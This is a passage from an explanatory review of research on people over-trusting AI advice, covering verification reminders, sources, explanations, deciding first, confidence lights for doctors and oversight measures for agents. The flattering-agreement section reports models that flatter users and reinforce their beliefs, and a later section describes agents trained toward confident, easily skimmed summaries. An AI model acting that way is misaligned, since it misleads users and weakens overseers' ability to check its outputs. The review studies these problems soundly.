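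A comparison group got ordinary advice, and a second group got the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third group got advice in which the researchers had highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group read reasoning that supported an answer without stating it.

On the LSAT questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice more often. With the other two changes, people rejected more wrong advice but also tended to reject more right advice, though the second effect could be due to chance. On the jars, none of the changes improved the balance.

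Bo and colleagues measured the balance by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This ratio can be misleading by itself, so an office would need to see both rates. For example, if caseworkers accept 80% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2. If a warning reduces these rates to 40% and 15%, the ratio rises to almost 2.7, even though caseworkers now reject half of the correct drafts they used to accept.

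It is surprising that the reminder worked, since adding "Verify" to the instructions in Skitka's flight simulations made no significant difference. The result comes from two LSAT questions in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a message that never changes, so the result is only weak evidence for putting a permanent warning under every draft.

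### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Unlike a warning, a source gives people something to check an answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most of the public gets wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links.

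| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The rise for right answers might be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions with plausible wrong answers.

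The best format for accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people with sources alone got 52.6% of the questions right, compared with 51.5% for people who also had an explanation. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, people with sources alone would score about 71% and people who also had an explanation about 77%. The explanation would lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and most of those answers would be right. Adding it would improve accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 57% of questions. An office that cares most about rare, serious errors might still leave the explanation out.

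Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked at least one in only about a quarter of the cases that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources could make things worse, since some participants found an answer more credible simply because it had links. A caseworker who sees the statute cited beside "60 days" may take the citation as proof without opening it, much as lawyers have accepted invented judgments.

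Only three of Theta's wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictory explanations were for different questions than the consistent ones, so something else about those questions might account for the difference.

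Kim and colleagues suggest software that highlights contradictions. This could help with a letter that gives 60 days in one paragraph and 30 in another. It would miss the error in the caseworker's draft, because the draft didn't contradict itself.

### Flattering agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a model's agreement with users can also reinforce what they already believe and discourage critical evaluation. If the caseworker types "the limit is 60 days, isn't it?" and the model agrees, she may think she has confirmed the deadline, although the figure came from her own question.

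*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested flattery in personal matters. Models approved of users' conduct more often than people judging the same situations did. In experiments, participants who got flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the flattering model more. Mitchell and colleagues take this as evidence that an interaction can feel satisfying while weakening the scepticism that oversight requires.

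Personal conflicts have no verifiably correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether flattery makes people accept more wrong outputs. Researchers could test this by asking people factual questions, letting them discuss their answers with either a flattering or a neutral model, and counting how many right and wrong answers they kept.

Developers may encourage both flattery and overconfidence by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such training is one reason explanations sound more certain than the models' probabilities warrant, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possible reason they give is that, after a model produces an answer, the most probable next text is text that supports it.

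### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules that address these problems. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, express neither more nor less confidence than is justified, avoid flattery, and support users' independent thinking. Dependence is acceptable under the constitution if the user would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can simply write a working program for someone who has no wish to learn programming.

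The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, to avoid flattering users, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the model and isolation from other people.

By these standards, a system that drafts refusal letters should point out a doubtful deadline, and should not agree with a caseworker who suggests the wrong one. But the documents state what the companies intend, and aren't evidence that models behave this way or that users check more when models do. The models Okumura tested, for example, mostly left out their warning about causation when asked for practical advice. Testing whether the rules work would require giving people models that follow them to different degrees, then measuring how many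 right and wrong outputs people accept.

The two companies' rules on uncertainty also depend on a model's probabilities being informative. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong deadline, a draft that states the deadline with matching confidence will mislead the caseworker.

### Making people decide first

Some remedies change when or how people see the AI's answer, but not the answer itself. In cognitive forcing, the design of the screen makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. In the simplest version, people record their own decision before they see the AI's answer, so that it doesn't become the starting point for their thinking.

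*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea before chatbots were common. Its 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. In different versions, they had to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation, and participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Mitchell and colleagues cite these ratings as a sign that companies may have to choose between protecting users' judgement and pleasing them.

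Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, including the comparison group. Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% after reading the advice. If they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the model's, they would have scored 62.1%. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without this step.

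The advice that didn't state its answer was a stronger form of forcing, because people had to work out what it implied. With the jars, for example, they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. People given this version followed bad advice less often on both tasks. But by the most sensitive measure, they also ignored more good advice about the jars, and they took significantly more time. Some may have decided the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

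A benefits office could use forcing for the few facts that matter most. Before a draft opens, the caseworker would enter the deadline, and the program would alert her if the draft contained a different one. This would take seconds and would make her form her own view of the deadline, which she didn't do when she signed the letter. It wouldn't help if she also believed the limit was 60 days. The office couldn't do this for all thirty statements in a letter, because then she might as well write the letter herself.

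### Explanations that make checking cheap

The explanations in Kim's experiment made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, but other kinds of explanation can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They tested this by having 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five experiments.

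When people used AI to solve a maze, explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking a suggested route much easier than solving the maze. Explanations helped less when they were hard to follow. People also relied on the AI less blindly when more money was at stake. Spatola concludes that officials may still defer to a system if its explanations are too cumbersome to verify in the time they have.

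In the cost model for checking, a good explanation reduces *c*, the effort a check takes. Suppose a caseworker reads in a draft that applicants get 60 days "to allow time to seek advice". The reason sounds plausible, but she would still have to search the statute to check the deadline. If the draft instead shows the clause that sets the deadline, she can compare the two numbers in a few seconds. The display must copy the clause directly from the statute, because a model could invent the clause too.

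An experiment with physicians and language models fits this account, although it was not designed to test it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of advice on radiology cases. Doctors who got the model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and doctors who got a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but both differences could easily be due to chance. According to HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, while the list made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

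Doctors already use lists of possible diagnoses in their own work, so a familiar format evidently doesn't guarantee good checking. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because a doctor can compare each step with the image and stop at the first wrong one. A list may contain several plausible suggestions but little that a doctor can use to test them.

Step-by-step reasoning can help a doctor as long as it contains claims the doctor can check, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. But many of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed while they used ChatGPT believed that its explanations showed how it reached its answers, which could lead them to trust a neat argument too much.

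### A traffic light for doctors

Another way to reduce the effort of checking is to tell people which outputs need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors, all of whom had taken AI training. As in the flawed-advice group of the team's first trial, each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, this time from version 5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

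Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light.

The ratings were averages from three language models, which the trial's registration (reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also produced the advice, so only two of the three raters came from other developers. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

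The reviewers who graded the answers didn't know which group each doctor was in. The planned marking scheme, given on a website that tracks clinical trials (Syfrah, 2026), awarded one point for each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding for or against it, and up to three points for the next steps. The choice of leading diagnosis counted heavily, with 18 points for the most accurate choice and nine for a reasonable one.

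In the trial, doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large.

The overall score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it can't show whether the cues passed both tests of a good remedy. The average gain of 7.6 points could mean that the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice and raised scores by about 15 points in the three with errors. It could also mean that they made doctors doubt sound advice, lowering scores by five points in each of those cases, and raised scores by about 20 points in the flawed ones. The registration includes a plan to compare results across the colours, which would help to show which happened.

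The doctors most likely let the machines decide where they should look hardest, then used their own judgement there. A doctor could have deferred to the raters by ignoring ChatGPT whenever the light was red, without considering whether its recommendation was wrong. But a red light doesn't supply a diagnosis, so to score well on the case she still had to find the right one from her own knowledge or a reference work.

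Researchers could test this by giving some recommendations the wrong light. Doctors who judged for themselves would keep most sound recommendations marked red and reject most flawed ones marked green, while doctors who deferred to the lights would do the opposite. The trial also tested the two cues only together, so the general reminder about ChatGPT's accuracy may explain part of the gain.

Deferring to the lights would still reduce errors if the lights were accurate. They may be less accurate in a hospital than in this trial, because the researchers deliberately wrote the errors into the advice. A model may easily detect a mistake it would never have made. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may rate it highly for the same reasons that led to the mistake, and models trained on similar text may give it a high rating too. Xu and colleagues found such misplaced confidence in GPT-5-mini.

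A green light on a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check. The benefits office would have the same problem with a program that highlighted doubtful sentences but failed to highlight the deadline. The office could limit the damage by having caseworkers check a random sample of the drafts marked green, which would also show how often the lights are wrong.

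### Direct answers and support for deliberation

Most of these trials took place in a single session, so they show how people respond to a remedy when it is new. Spatola studied what happens as people get used to a system, comparing AI assistance that gives direct answers with assistance that supports people's own deliberation. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

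An office that compared the two designs in their first week might therefore choose the wrong one, because direct answers would save time immediately but the damage to checking would appear only after caseworkers got used to them. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and monitoring overreliance once the system is in use.

His article in Tech Policy Press describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so an office couldn't use it to calculate whether the time saved is worth the errors missed. It also covers only whether people detect wrong guidance. A system that encouraged deliberation might make people reject more good guidance, or take longer to reach the same answer.

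In the benefits office, a system that supports deliberation might first list the facts in the file for and against the applicant, then ask the caseworker for her decision before drafting the letter. She would be more likely to notice that a hospital stay was missing from the list, because she would look at the reasons for the refusal before reading a persuasive letter explaining it. This design suits the decision better than the deadline, which requires no deliberation.

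Spatola also thinks the workplace affects how people use any design. A prompt to think carefully may do little if a manager rewards speed and treats the system's answer as the default.

### Proposals for people who oversee agents

An AI agent that takes many steps by itself gives its overseer more to check and less time to check it. Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures to address this, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents. The table shows how some of these measures might work if the benefits office had an agent that processed whole claims.

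| Proposal | Possible use in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The overseer records her own view first | The caseworker decides on the claim before she sees the agent's decision |
| The agent may do only certain things without approval | It can send reminders but not refusals |
| The overseer reviews related actions together | She sees all the changes to a claim at once instead of approving each one |
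| Software checks whatever needs no judgement | A program compares every deadline with a table |
| Questions interrupt important approvals | She has to say what evidence would change her mind |
| Overseers keep practising the work | She decides some claims without the agent |
| Overseers take breaks and change tasks | Nobody approves claims for a whole day |
| Nobody who gains from an approval gives it | Her pay doesn't depend on how many claims she closes |

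These proposals are largely untested for agents. Reviewing actions together, for example, could reduce the fatigue of repeated approvals, or it could produce a list so long that the caseworker approves it unread. Mitchell and colleagues base the proposals on research into older automation and the design of computer systems. The experiments in which people decided first support one of the proposals, but they used simpler tasks and a single output at a time.

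Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any one measure to be enough. Several of their proposals, such as breaks and audits, don't depend on the overseer noticing that her attention has slipped. Mitchell and colleagues also give developers a reason to care about the quality of approvals. If a company trains its agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, it may train agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make checking even harder for future overseers.

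Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions while it works. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are part of the solution, but argue that a better log doesn't help someone who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject. Both replies are plausible, and only trials could show how much each measure would help.

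Of the proposals, planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches would help such trials most. A benefits office could plant errors in its draft letters, as long as a program corrected any missed ones before the letters went out. Suppose it gives one caseworker 20 drafts with wrong deadlines over a month and she corrects eight. Her estimated catch rate is 40%, but with so few drafts, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If ten caseworkers together correct 80 of 200, the range for the group narrows to roughly 33% to 47%.

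Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge individual performance. Caseworkers would then have a reason to look mainly for the kinds of error that the office plants. They might also start changing correct drafts to be safe, which would look like an improvement if the office counted only the planted errors they caught.

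The office could avoid both problems by reporting results only for whole teams and also counting how many correct deadlines each team changes. It could then try a remedy, such as having staff enter the deadline first, in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and compare both counts after several months of ordinary work.
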